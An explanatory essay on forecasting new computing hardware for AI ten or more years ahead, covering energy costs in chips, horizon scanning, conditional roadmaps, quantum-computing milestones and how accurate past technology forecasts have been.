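# Forecasting new computing paradigms for AI ten or more years ahead, and the limits of foresight from early signals

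## What is a computing paradigm, and when has one arrived?

A computing paradigm is a way of building computers that differs from others in its physical devices, its architecture or how it represents information. Artificial intelligence runs almost entirely on one paradigm, digital chips made of silicon transistors using a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Physicists and engineers have worked on alternatives for decades. A successful one could change how much computing AI developers can use, what it costs and who can make the hardware, so governments, chip companies and researchers try to spot such changes ten or more years ahead. Their task is harder because "new" and "arrived" are ambiguous. "New" can describe anything from a different arrangement of ordinary transistors to a machine that computes with light, and "arrived" can describe a single device in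 a laboratory or the equipment that fills most data centers.

### Transistors, matrices and memory

A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. CMOS circuits combine n-type transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, with p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. In an inverter, the simplest such circuit, a p-type transistor sits between the power supply and the output, an n-type sits between the output and ground, and both gates share one input. A high input (a 1) connects the output to ground and cuts it off from the supply, so the output falls to 0. A low input does the reverse. With two transistors of each type, an engineer can make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build circuits for every other logical function from NAND gates alone,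 including the adders and multipliers that do arithmetic on binary numbers.

At rest, one transistor of each pair blocks, so hardly any current runs from supply to ground. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, writes the power of a CMOS chip as the sum of two terms:

$$P = V I_{\text{leak}} + \alpha C V^2 F$$

Here $V$ is the supply voltage, $I_{\text{leak}}$ is the current that flows through transistors that are nominally off, $C$ is the capacitance of the transistors and wiring, $\alpha$ is the average fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, and $F$ is the clock frequency. The leakage term was negligible in early CMOS and grew as transistors shrank. The second term is the power used by switching.

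Most of that switching, in AI, goes into one operation. A neural network, the type of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of layers, and each layer multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a table of learned numbers $W$, the weights:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each term in the sum takes one multiplication and one addition. When a chip processes many lists at once, it multiplies one matrix by another. Liu, Mo and colleagues note in *Joule is FLOP* (2026) that matrix programs account for the vast majority of the time and energy used when a language model trains or processes a prompt.

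The weights have to travel from memory to the arithmetic units, and the trip can cost far more than the sum. For Nvidia's A100 chip, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, use measured values of 0.70 picojoules per matrix operation and about 105 picojoules per byte from the main memory beside the processor. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so fetching it costs about 210 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition together cost 1.4. That is a ratio of 150 to 1. What matters in practice is how often the chip uses each weight before it has to fetch it again. If it uses it $n$ times, the energy per multiply-and-add, leaving aside movement within the chip, is roughly

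$$E \approx 1.4 + \frac{210}{n} \ \text{picojoules.}$$

For a large matrix multiplication, $n$ runs into the thousands and the second term almost vanishes. Liu and colleagues measured the multiplication of two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns on Nvidia's newer B200 chip, and found that data movement took 17.9% of the energy, including 3.8% for reads from main memory. A language model, however, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With a single user, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for only one multiply-and-add, so $n$ is 1 and memory takes more than 99% of the energy in the formula. Serving many users at once raises $n$ for the weights, but each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must reread at every step.

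So the common claim that moving data takes more energy than computing is true for text generation but not for large multiplications. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper from Google, predicts that the memory problem will get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. According to the formula, at $n = 1$, a better switch that cut the energy used for arithmetic tenfold but left the memory unchanged would reduce total energy by only about 0.6%.

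### Three levels of novelty

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a survey that chip researchers maintain for their industry. Its *Beyond CMOS* (2023) treats a computer as a stack of layers, which is useful for sorting proposals. The bottom layer is the physical quantity that carries information, such as the position of a bead on an abacus or electric charge in a CMOS chip. Above it are the device that holds and changes this quantity, the representation that encodes data in it, and the architecture that organizes devices into a machine. A proposal can be new in its device, representation or architecture, and is often new in more than one.

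The move from bipolar transistors to CMOS changed the device but not the binary logic built on it. The Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer, used bipolar transistors, which were fast but drew substantial current even when idle. Etiemble says this idle current is why they disappeared from digital chips once CMOS had matured.

Processing-in-memory is a change of architecture. It places small processors on the memory chip itself, so that fewer numbers have to travel. The transistors can be ordinary and the numbers remain binary. (Ma and Patterson doubt that it suits language models in data centers, because programmers would have to cut a model into pieces small enough for memory banks of 32 to 64 megabytes.)

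Analog computing represents a number as the size of a voltage or a current instead of a string of bits, and it uses the physics of the circuit to add. Engineers can build analog circuits out of CMOS transistors, which is a good reason to treat the representation of information separately from the device.

A new technology at one level of the computing stack tends to force changes at other levels. The IRDS warns that many emerging devices cannot simply replace CMOS transistors and will need new circuits, architectures and even software. Conte (2020) ranks approaches by how much of the stack, from device to algorithm, they disrupt. The least disruptive is "More Moore", the continued improvement of existing chips, and the most disruptive is computing that abandons the von Neumann design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory.

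The graphics processor (GPU), on which most AI now runs, was a milder departure from earlier hardware than its effects would suggest. It needed no new physics, and it uses CMOS transistors and binary numbers as earlier processors did. Only its architecture was new, with many simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Engineers had designed it for drawing images, but it happened to suit matrix multiplication. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) attribute the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training AI.

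### Four stages of arrival

People who disagree about whether a technology has arrived are often talking about different achievements. The table separates these achievements into four stages, and its last column applies the stages to STT-MRAM, a memory device that stores each bit as a direction of magnetization and keeps it when the power is off.

| Stage | What must be true | STT-MRAM in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
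| Laboratory demonstration | A working device or small system exists | Yes |
| Product on sale | Customers can buy it for some use, whether or not that use is AI | Yes |
| Competitive for some AI work | It matches or beats established hardware on a real AI task | Not shown |
| Main supplier of AI computing | It provides most of the computing that AI uses | No |

By 2023, magnetic memory had arrived for some jobs that flash memory would otherwise do, but not for the two that matter most in an AI processor, the fast cache beside the arithmetic units and the large main memory. According to the IRDS, the manufacturers TSMC, GlobalFoundries and Samsung had announced that they were ready to build STT-MRAM, a type of magnetic memory, into other chips, and separate memory products were on the market. For the cache, researchers had laboratory cells that switched reliably in 10 nanoseconds, and a benchmarking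 study projected energy savings in less than half the area, but writing in less than 10 nanoseconds still took too much power. Replacing main memory was an open research question.

GPUs have passed all four stages, though in two different markets. They were sold for graphics before anyone used them to train a large neural network, and they became competitive for AI around 2010 to 2012. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put GPUs' current share of AI chip revenue at roughly 80%. Revenue can understate the computing supplied by chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centers, but GPUs' lead is large enough to qualify for the fourth stage. A technology can reach one stage without reaching the next, and a forecast is hard to check unless it names the stage it predicts.

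### What more computing does for AI

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Sastry and colleagues single out compute because the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers apply more of it. Patel and Singh report that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and that training Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, took about twenty times as many. Compute also limits how a model can be used after training, because the cost of running it determines how many people can use it and how long it can work on a problem.

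Computing power is only one input to AI. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some specialized systems perform impressively on a small fraction of the computing that the largest models need. Unlike algorithms, AI chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making them, so governments can use export controls to restrict access to them. A paradigm whose hardware other factories could make might weaken those controls even if it were no faster than CMOS.

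### Forecasts, scenarios and possibilities

Current candidates include optical, neuromorphic, analog in-memory, superconducting, reversible, probabilistic, thermodynamic, quantum and biological computing. Claims about their future take several logical forms, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

A point forecast names one date or one value. *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (Gasarch, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) reports one from Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Moore said his law would no longer hold by 2025. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) published tables of point forecasts. Its *Emerging Research Devices* (2005) gave the smallest features of standard memory chips as 80 nanometers in 2005 and projected 18 nanometers for 2018. Such forecasts are easy to check afterwards,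 but a single number doesn't show how confident the forecaster was.

A probability distribution over dates does. Let $T$ be the year in which a technology reaches a stated stage. The forecast is then a curve,

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

the probability that the technology has reached the stage by year $t$. The curve need not climb to 1, because the technology may never get there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster gives optical computing a 10% chance of becoming the main supplier of AI computing by 2036, 25% by 2046 and 40% ever. This forecaster has no median date at all. Anyone who insists on a single "most likely year" will get an answer that drops the larger part of the forecast, the 60% chance of never.

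A scenario is a coherent account of how events might unfold, with no probability attached. For example, electricity shortages might hold back data centers in the 2030s, leading buyers to accept less flexible chips in return for lower power bills, and a hardware company that had been selling to a small market could suddenly have large customers. Planners use scenarios to find out where a plan would fail, so a scenario can be useful without being likely.

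The weakest form is the statement that something is possible. According to the IRDS, reversible computers offer the "potential to greatly exceed the energy efficiency of all other approaches" to general digital computation. This claim about physics and engineering is compatible with arrival in 2035, in 2135 or never. Other statements fall between the forms. In *RTA: Future Computing*, the UK Government Office for Science (2025) judges that new paradigms are unlikely to replace classical computing entirely and likely to join it in hybrid systems. That judgment includes a likelihood but no numerical probability or deadline, so nobody can say when it would count as wrong.

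How far any of these forms can be trusted depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Some questions involve risk with known odds. A factory that has made millions of chips of one design can estimate what share of the next batch will be defective, and buyer and seller can base a contract on that estimate. Uncertainty is called deep when the parties cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them.

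Forecasts of new computing hardware can run into all of these disagreements. The list of possible outcomes is open-ended, partly because the computing that AI requires may change. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which generate a whole output at once and then refine it, need more arithmetic and do not share the memory problem of ordinary text generation. A technology that looks useless for the AI of 2026 might therefore suit the AI of 2040, or the other way round. Probabilities are disputed because there are few comparable cases and specialists disagree about which cases are comparable. People may also value the same outcome differently. Cheap chips from new suppliers would be good news for a small AI company but bad news for a government that relies on export controls. A forecaster can still write down a thoughtful curve $F(t)$, but another competent forecaster can reject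 it without making a mistake.

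## How do analysts look for possible breaks without naming a date?

Analysts can search for new computing hardware, and even prepare for it, without drawing the curve $F(t)$. They can collect early signs of change, work out what a technology would do if it matured, or measure how far engineers still have to go. These methods differ in what a reader can check afterwards, which matters because nobody can learn from a statement that no later event could contradict.

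### Horizon scanning and weak signals

The search for early signs has roots in business strategy, including the work of Igor Ansoff, a Russian-American mathematician who helped found the field of strategic management. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he pointed out that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on a lack of such systems.

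Ansoff proposed that managers start responding while information is still vague. He ranked signals on five levels by how much a manager knows. At the lowest level, that of weak signals, the manager senses a threat or an opportunity but cannot say where it comes from. The manager knows the source at the second level, the nature, size and timing of the effects at the third, the possible responses at the fourth, and the outcome at the fifth. A manager who waits for the fifth level has little left to decide. Ansoff's *Strategic issue management* (1980) compared this "real time" response with planning at fixed intervals. *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, describes the aim as readiness to detect and respond to change.

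*Models of Horizon Scanning*, a 2015 study for the European Commission by Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for early signs of potentially important developments. The search covers weak signals, trends, persistent problems and "wild cards", which are unlikely events that would have large effects. An organization can scan continuously, at regular intervals or once for a particular decision.

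*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) divides horizon scanning into five stages, which fit computing hardware equally well. The team first decides what to look for, such as any device or architecture that could greatly change how much energy AI uses. It then lists possible signals and where they might appear, such as research papers, patents or the programs of funding agencies. Next, it monitors those sources and turns the raw material into usable records. Fourth, it assesses what the signals might mean. Finally, it reports on their quality and urgency to people who can act.

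The fourth stage is harder than the others because most data are noisy, so analysts rarely raise an alarm over one odd result. The further evidence they look for may be just as ambiguous.

Much of the work is filtering, as a recent British scan shows. For *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1*, Joinson, Ryan and colleagues (2026) of CRANE, a cybersecurity research network, gathered more than 80 emerging technologies from lists by consultancies, engineering societies, research funders and government bodies. They cut these to 63 by merging some, dropping those with no obvious bearing on cybersecurity and moving the most distant to a watch list. A two-round Delphi survey of experts, followed by workshops, concentrated on 26. The weakness of this procedure is that it was unlikely to pick up a technology that no consultancy or funder had noticed, because most of its sources were themselves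 lists.

Joinson and colleagues did include dates in their table of 63 technologies, with mainstream adoption of optical computing expected between 2035 and 2045 and of neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's architecture, between 2037 and 2045. Two AI tools drafted these ranges and the researchers edited them, so the ranges deserve less weight than dates from an expert survey or a measured trend. The scan would have worked equally well without dates, because listing a technology means only that somebody thought it could matter and doesn't indicate how likely it is to arrive.

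### Conditional roadmaps

A technology roadmap normally has a time axis. Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo, Ilevbare and colleagues (2023), in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, describe roadmapping as a visual planning tool for near-, medium- and long-term research needs. Roadmapping suits an industry that knows roughly what it will build next, but it is much less suited to the period after that.

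The European project Eurolab-4-HPC faced this problem when planning supercomputer research for about 2023 to 2030. For the next generation, exascale machines capable of $10^{18}$ operations per second, its experts could cite official plans for 2020 in China and Japan, 2021 or 2022 in the United States, and 2024 or 2025 in Europe. In *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing*, Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) judged planning beyond those machines "highly speculative". They selected disruptive technologies that might become feasible within a decade, then assessed what hardware each would allow and what that hardware would mean for software and applications. Their results roughly followed the form "IF the technology is ready, THEN the impact could be ...".

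They also preferred to call the document a "vision" instead of a roadmap, because timings were hard to predict and the project had no direct control over whether anyone would carry out the vision. A roadmap written by people who control the budgets is partly a statement of intent, and its dates can come true because those people fund the work.

Let $A$ be the event that a technology matures and $B$ the consequence. Someone who writes "if $A$, then $B$" makes a claim about $P(B \mid A)$, the probability of the consequence given that the technology matures, and leaves $P(A)$ open. The two multiply:

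$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

An engineer might be 90% sure that a technology would have a certain consequence if it matured, but give it only a 5% chance of maturing. The chance of both is then 4.5%, which readers will badly overestimate if they overlook the condition.

Some of the European document's conditional statements contradict the usual expectation that new hardware makes programming harder. If optical networks on a chip make distant memory almost as quick to reach as nearby memory, programmers may no longer need to keep data close to the processor. If graphene, nanotubes or diamond allow much higher clock speeds, programs that cannot be split into parallel parts could run faster without a redesign. If a new memory matches today's main memory in speed and price but keeps its contents without power, supercomputers could save their state in case of a crash with less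 overhead, or no longer need to save it.

The most useful conclusions hold under several different assumptions about the future. Ungerer and colleagues expected some new type of permanent memory to far outpace flash but did not know which, so they advised research projects to design systems that could switch to the winning type even if the project began with another.

A conditional statement can still be too cautious to test. If it follows an uncertain "if" with an uncertain consequence, such as "the impact could be", hardly any outcome would count against it. Readers can check a claim like "If the device reaches this energy, total energy will fall by half" once the device reaches that energy.

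### Scoring devices against future CMOS

The chip industry's roadmap, the ITRS, used expert scores to compare devices too immature for a production schedule. Specialists scored each device on its potential (how well it might perform if its development succeeded) and its risk (how doubtful that success was). They compared it with CMOS as the industry projected it for later years.

A new device can look better than today's transistors but worse than the ones it will eventually compete with. Suppose a new switch uses one third of the energy of today's CMOS transistor. If engineers cut the CMOS transistor's energy use to a quarter of today's level while others develop the switch, the switch will use a third more energy than its rival when it arrives. Comparing the switch with future CMOS requires choosing a year for the CMOS projection, but it doesn't require predicting when the switch will be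 ready.

Adding the potential and risk scores together loses information. For example, if both are scored from 1 to 3 and a high risk score means that the experts see few obstacles, a device with outstanding potential and severe obstacles gets $3 + 1 = 4$, and one with modest potential and moderate obstacles gets $2 + 2 = 4$. A funder of basic research may want the first and a manufacturer the second. Averaging the experts' scores also hides disagreement, since a panel split evenly between 1 and 3 has the same average as one in which everyone chose 2.

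The output ranks devices by current opinion. It does not give the probability that the top device will reach the market, but years later anyone can compare the scores with what the devices achieved.

### Milestones and how far apart they are

Between 2000 and 2017, the consultancy Gartner put quantum computing on its list of emerging technologies 11 times, and each time it judged commercial use to be more than ten years away. Such a label can stay the same whether or not engineers make progress. A committee of the US National Academies tried to improve on this by measuring how much engineering progress was still needed.

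A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Operations on them often go wrong. Engineers hope to combine many error-prone physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, and a large machine would need thousands of these. For the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019), the committee proposed two measures. The first is the time it takes builders to double the number of physical qubits while the average error rate stays constant. Holding the error rate fixed is essential, because a company could otherwise report progress by adding qubits that hardly work. The second measure is the number of logical qubits:

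$$N_{\text{logical}} = \frac{N_{\text{physical}}}{k(\varepsilon)}$$

Here $k(\varepsilon)$ is the number of physical qubits needed for one logical qubit when the physical error rate is $\varepsilon$. Dividing a machine's physical qubits by $k$ gives its number of logical qubits, so the measure reflects both the quantity and the quality of the physical qubits. For the first machines it is less than one. A hypothetical machine with 1,000 physical qubits and $k = 2{,}000$, for example, has half a logical qubit. If better components reduce $k$ to 500, the same number of physical qubits makes two logical qubits.

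The committee added a series of milestone machines, starting from the roughly 24 qubits and 5% error rate of 2018:

| Milestone | Timing, as the committee saw it in 2018 |
|---|---|
| About 100 qubits, errors below 0.5%, and a task that no conventional computer can do | Expected by the early 2020s, exact date uncertain |
| Error correction that makes qubits more reliable | Similar |
| A commercially useful machine | Depends on finding an application; funding would probably suffer if none appeared by the mid to late 2020s |
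| A fault-tolerant machine of more than 1,000 qubits, built from linked modules | Unknown |

The committee gave dates only for the nearest steps, for which it had evidence. It concluded that it was too early to predict when a scalable quantum computer would exist. It did forecast that a machine able to break RSA 2048, a widely used form of encryption, would be "highly unexpected" within a decade.

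Its own figures show why it didn't name a date. From the 2018 starting point, a machine of that size would need about 16 more doublings of the qubit count and 9 halvings of the error rate, reaching roughly 1.6 million qubits with an error rate near 0.01%. Doubling the count at a constant error rate had historically taken more than two years. After 2016, one type of machine seemed to be doubling every year, but there were very few data points. Sixteen doublings would take until 2050 at two years each, or until 2034 at one year each. This 16-year difference comes from uncertainty about the doubling rate alone, before considering the error rate.

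The negative forecast had better evidence. Leaders of other large engineering projects, including a fusion reactor and new memory chips, told the committee that such projects take about 8 to 10 years from a finished design to a working system. In mid-2018 nobody had publicly announced a design for a large error-corrected quantum computer, so for the public projects, at least, those 8 to 10 years had not yet begun.

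Some milestones are hard to use because they measure progress against a competing technology that also keeps improving. D-Wave had sold quantum annealers, machines specialized for optimization problems, since 2011, but researchers had countered all its initial claims of a speed advantage by writing better programs for ordinary computers. Other milestones are hard to check because companies don't always publish the necessary data. Several had announced chips with more than 50 superconducting qubits, yet the largest superconducting machine with a published error rate had 20. The National Academies asked builders to adopt common reporting rules, since a measure is of little use if only some of them report it.

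### One result, written three ways

Suppose that a university laboratory publishes a photonic processor, a chip that computes with light. It multiplies a list of 64 numbers by a 64-by-64 matrix, and its optical part uses 0.1 picojoules per multiply-and-add, against 1.4 for the arithmetic on Nvidia's A100. The figure leaves out the lasers and the circuits that convert numbers between electrical and optical form. (The result is invented.)

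A horizon scanner might record it as a weak signal:

> A laboratory has shown an optical matrix multiplier whose optical part uses very little energy. This could point to cheaper AI computing. The signs to look for are an energy figure that includes the lasers and signal conversion, and a similar result from another laboratory.

Five years later, a reader can check whether the two follow-ups appeared. If they didn't, the scanner still wasn't wrong, because the scanner wrote only that the result "could" point to something. The third sentence is the valuable one because without it, a later reader could count almost any news about optics as confirmation.

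The same result can support a conditional statement:

> If a complete optical unit, including lasers and converters, performs a multiply-and-add using 0.14 picojoules at the accuracy AI needs, the energy used by a large matrix multiplication will fall by more than 80%, but the energy used to generate text for a single user will hardly change.

A reader can test the reasoning before anyone builds the unit. Under the earlier formula, with each weight serving 4,000 operations per fetch, the energy per operation falls from about 1.45 to 0.19 picojoules, or by 87%. For one user's text generation, the saving is still 0.6%, as in the earlier example. But the formula ignores the movement of data within the chip. Liu and colleagues measured all data movement at 17.9% of the energy used. If that amount stayed the same and everything else fell tenfold, the saving on a large multiplication would be about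 74%, so the statement's author should lower the claim. The consequence can be tested only if somebody builds the unit. If nobody does, the author should get no credit for a correct prediction.

A milestone needs a threshold:

This milestone is reached when a complete optical unit of at least 256 by 256 uses less than 0.5 picojoules per multiply-and-add, matches the accuracy of a digital chip on a named AI test, and a second laboratory confirms the result. It has not been reached. The present size is 64 by 64, and the total energy use is unknown.

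With this version, anyone can check on any day whether the threshold has been passed, and can partly check how far away it is, since the width of the matrix has to double twice. But the threshold may be the wrong one. Engineers could pass it and still have no product to sell, because the unit is too expensive to manufacture or nobody can program it.

### Scenarios as a guide to what to watch

Scenarios can widen the search for analysts who would otherwise look only for better chips and read only journals about chips. They began as a formal method at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that served the US Air Force, where Herman Kahn used them early in the Cold War to think through nuclear deterrence. Kahn often started with a future free of surprises and then departed from it, since he considered such a future unlikely. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive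 Technologies* (2010), another study from the US National Academies, distinguishes between using scenarios to explore how a technology might develop and using them to explore what people might do with it. According to the study, early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet failed to anticipate what people would do with them because forecasters did not imagine how falling prices and growing networks of users would reinforce each other.

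Planners can turn a scenario into a list of signals by working backward from it, a procedure known as backcasting. In the earlier scenario, electricity shortages lead data centers to buy less flexible but more efficient chips. Buyers would place trial orders before large ones, and before that somebody would have to write software that runs common AI models on the new chips. Earlier still, buyers would have to start caring about energy more than flexibility, perhaps because grid operators keep them waiting for connections. Analysts can look for each of these steps. A search confined to physics journals would miss the earliest one because it does not involve a new device.

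Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, recommend a systematically broad range of favorable and unfavorable scenarios. A government agency that imagines only threats might look for foreign chip factories that could get around its export controls but overlook a cheap memory technology that would help its own laboratories.

Backcasting quickly becomes unwieldy, though. With five scenarios, four paths to each and six steps on each path, a team has up to 120 things to monitor. Producing a scenario that differs from last year's news also takes imagination, and no procedure guarantees success. Planners can reuse the same scenarios to stress-test a plan by looking for places where it would fail.

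### Finding signals by computer

Scientists and companies publish far more papers and patents than any team can read, so analysts use software to look for patterns. The simplest is growth. If the number of papers on a subject rises from 100 to 800 a year over six years, it has doubled three times, or once every two years. Analysts need to compare this with the growth of publishing as a whole. If the total number of papers published each year doubled over the same period, the subject's share grew only fourfold.

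Analysts can use citations to find groups of related papers. A program links two papers if they cite the same earlier work, or if later papers cite both. The first kind of link exists as soon as a paper appears, but the second takes time to build up, which is a drawback when looking for early signs. The program then looks for groups of closely linked papers. A new group that draws on two previously separate fields, such as laser physics and machine learning, is a possible early sign.

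Other programs work on the text. To find the words that characterize a document, they commonly give each word $t$ in document $d$ a weight:

$$w_{d,t} = f_{d,t}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{D_t}\right)$$

Here $f_{d,t}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $D$ is the number of documents in the collection and $D_t$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose one paper in a collection of 100,000 uses both "photonic" and "result" six times. If 100 papers contain "photonic" and half of all papers contain "result", then "photonic" has a weight of about 60 in that paper and "result" has a weight of 6. Documents with similar weights probably concern similar subjects, so the program can group them, and a small group that has recently begun to grow may be worth examining.

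A topic model does the grouping in a more flexible way. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words:

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k p(w \mid k)\,p(k \mid d)$$

In a topic model, the probability of finding word $w$ in document $d$ is the sum, over all topics $k$, of the word's probability within the topic times the topic's share of the document. The software estimates both quantities from which words tend to occur together, so analysts don't have to define "optical computing" beforehand. If "waveguide", "interferometer" and "inference" begin to appear together, the model may assign them to one topic, and analysts can follow that topic's share of the literature from year to year.

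People still choose the collection, set the threshold for an alert and judge the candidates. Cuhls and colleagues think automation is not an option for issues that no single keyword or short phrase describes. This seriously limits the search for a new computing paradigm, which may not have an agreed name in its early years. Topic models ease the problem, but somebody still has to decide which documents to include. Analysts also cannot just load everything and look for connections, because a collection of a million items has on the order of $10^{12}$ possible pairs and $10^{18}$ possible triples, by the National Research Council's rough count.

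Newer AI systems can summarize literature and propose signals in plain language. Miles and colleagues consider them useful for this but want people to set the goals of a scan and check the output for fabrications. Even a system that makes no errors measures only how much attention a topic gets. A burst of papers about a device may mean that it has begun to work, that a funding agency has launched a program, or that many groups are trying to find out why it doesn't work.

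### What a permanent warning system would need

Most scans end with a report, which starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. The National Research Council's committee therefore explored what a persistent forecasting system would look like, one that continuously updates its forecast with new information. The committee also wanted the system to be open to a wide range of contributors, structured to cope with uncertainty, and easy to use, with historical data for comparison and constant efforts to reduce bias.

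The committee wanted forecasting to be open because experts tend to know their own field and miss solutions from neighboring ones. It recommended including both experts and the general public, from many countries and in many languages. It also urged forecasters to look in the tail of the probability distribution for developments that most people ignore. Forecasters were to produce a set of alternative futures, with signs to watch for, instead of one best guess.

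The committee then compared three existing systems with this ideal. The British government's Horizon Scanning Centre had developed Delta Scan with the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organization. William Halal had launched TechCast at George Washington University in 1998. The Institute for the Future's own project, X2 (later renamed Signtific), combined expert workshops with online role-playing games for the public.

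| System | Contributors | Output | Updates | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Scan | More than 250 experts | 100 short papers on science and technology over 50 years | In separate rounds, the latest in 2006 | One view of the future, with few surprises |
| TechCast | About 100 experts online | Adoption date, market size and confidence for 70 technologies | With every new answer | No published signs to watch for; unclear selection of experts |
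| X2 | Invited experts, and the public through games | Signals, forecasts and broader "perspectives" | Continuous online, with occasional workshops and games | Too few participants per forecast for meaningful probabilities |

None of the three systems met all the requirements, and all worked only in English. X2 was the most open. By November 2008, 235 invited experts had access to its online platform, which held 697 signals and 262 forecasts, and one game had attracted 7,000 players. But more than half of the signals came from experts in the United States. Delta Scan was the clearest and had helped the British government set priorities, although the National Research Council's committee found that its topics focused too narrowly on well-understood technologies.

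The committee objected to forecasts that present a single most likely future and hide the alternatives, not to dates themselves. It counted clear output among the strengths of TechCast, which asked experts when people would adopt each technology, and it suggested that X2 start asking for dates. A date is less open to the committee's objection if it comes with a stated confidence and experts keep revising it.

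The committee's test of success is more debatable. It held that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, even if it proves inaccurate. This makes sense for a warning that causes people to prevent what it warned of. But the test is very hard to apply, because nobody can observe what they would have decided without the forecast. It also makes it easy for a forecaster with a poor record to claim that the exercise was worthwhile.

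The committee wanted operators to keep a record of the disruptions they missed and to find out why. It found that all the information needed to foresee past surprises had often been available beforehand, and it blamed the failures on information overload, bias, scattered information and a lack of vision, among other causes. That information probably seems more telling in hindsight than it did at the time, since the same files would also have held evidence for many events that never happened. The committee could not determine from its own comparison how much a better system would help, because it rated Delta Scan, TechCast and X2 on their features and did not count how many of their predictions had come true.

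## How accurate have technology forecasts of ten years or more been?

Other researchers have counted how many past forecasts proved correct, which the National Research Council's committee did not do. Their main results range from under half to about three quarters, and forecasts about computing usually do better than the rest. These results are less encouraging for anyone looking for a new computing paradigm than they sound, because the studies define success in very different ways and many of the successful computing forecasts described something computers would do without specifying the kind of device.

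### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenarios at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it might still come true. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

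Averaging the scores gives odd results. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven judges think it came true. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is exactly 2 and it passes, although half of them think it hasn't happened. The scale also mixes up whether the thing happened with whether predicting it was impressive.

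Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. He attributes this to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. But two of the four best-rated forecasts didn't specify which hardware would succeed. One was for cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and would have been right whichever of the three was used. The other was for "pervasive business use of computers". Someone choosing between optical and superconducting chips needs a forecast of which hardware will succeed.

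Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. The wording is ambiguous, but a separate list in the book supports his reading. Kahn and Wiener gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought those on the main list were likelier than that.

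The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, shows what such overconfidence costs. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If someone gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, they would score $0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.55 \times 0.81 = 0.45$. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

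### Whether and when

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favorable result. It examines forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from unmanned systems to missiles and electronic warfare. Expert assessors rated the accuracy of each statement, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about acquiring and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, the same pattern as in Albright's study.

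A set of forecasts that were each about three-quarters right would have an average accuracy of 0.76, so that score doesn't mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts named research directions that had materialized or "remain promising" 20 years later. This figure is of little use to hardware buyers, because a technology can remain promising for a long time without becoming available.

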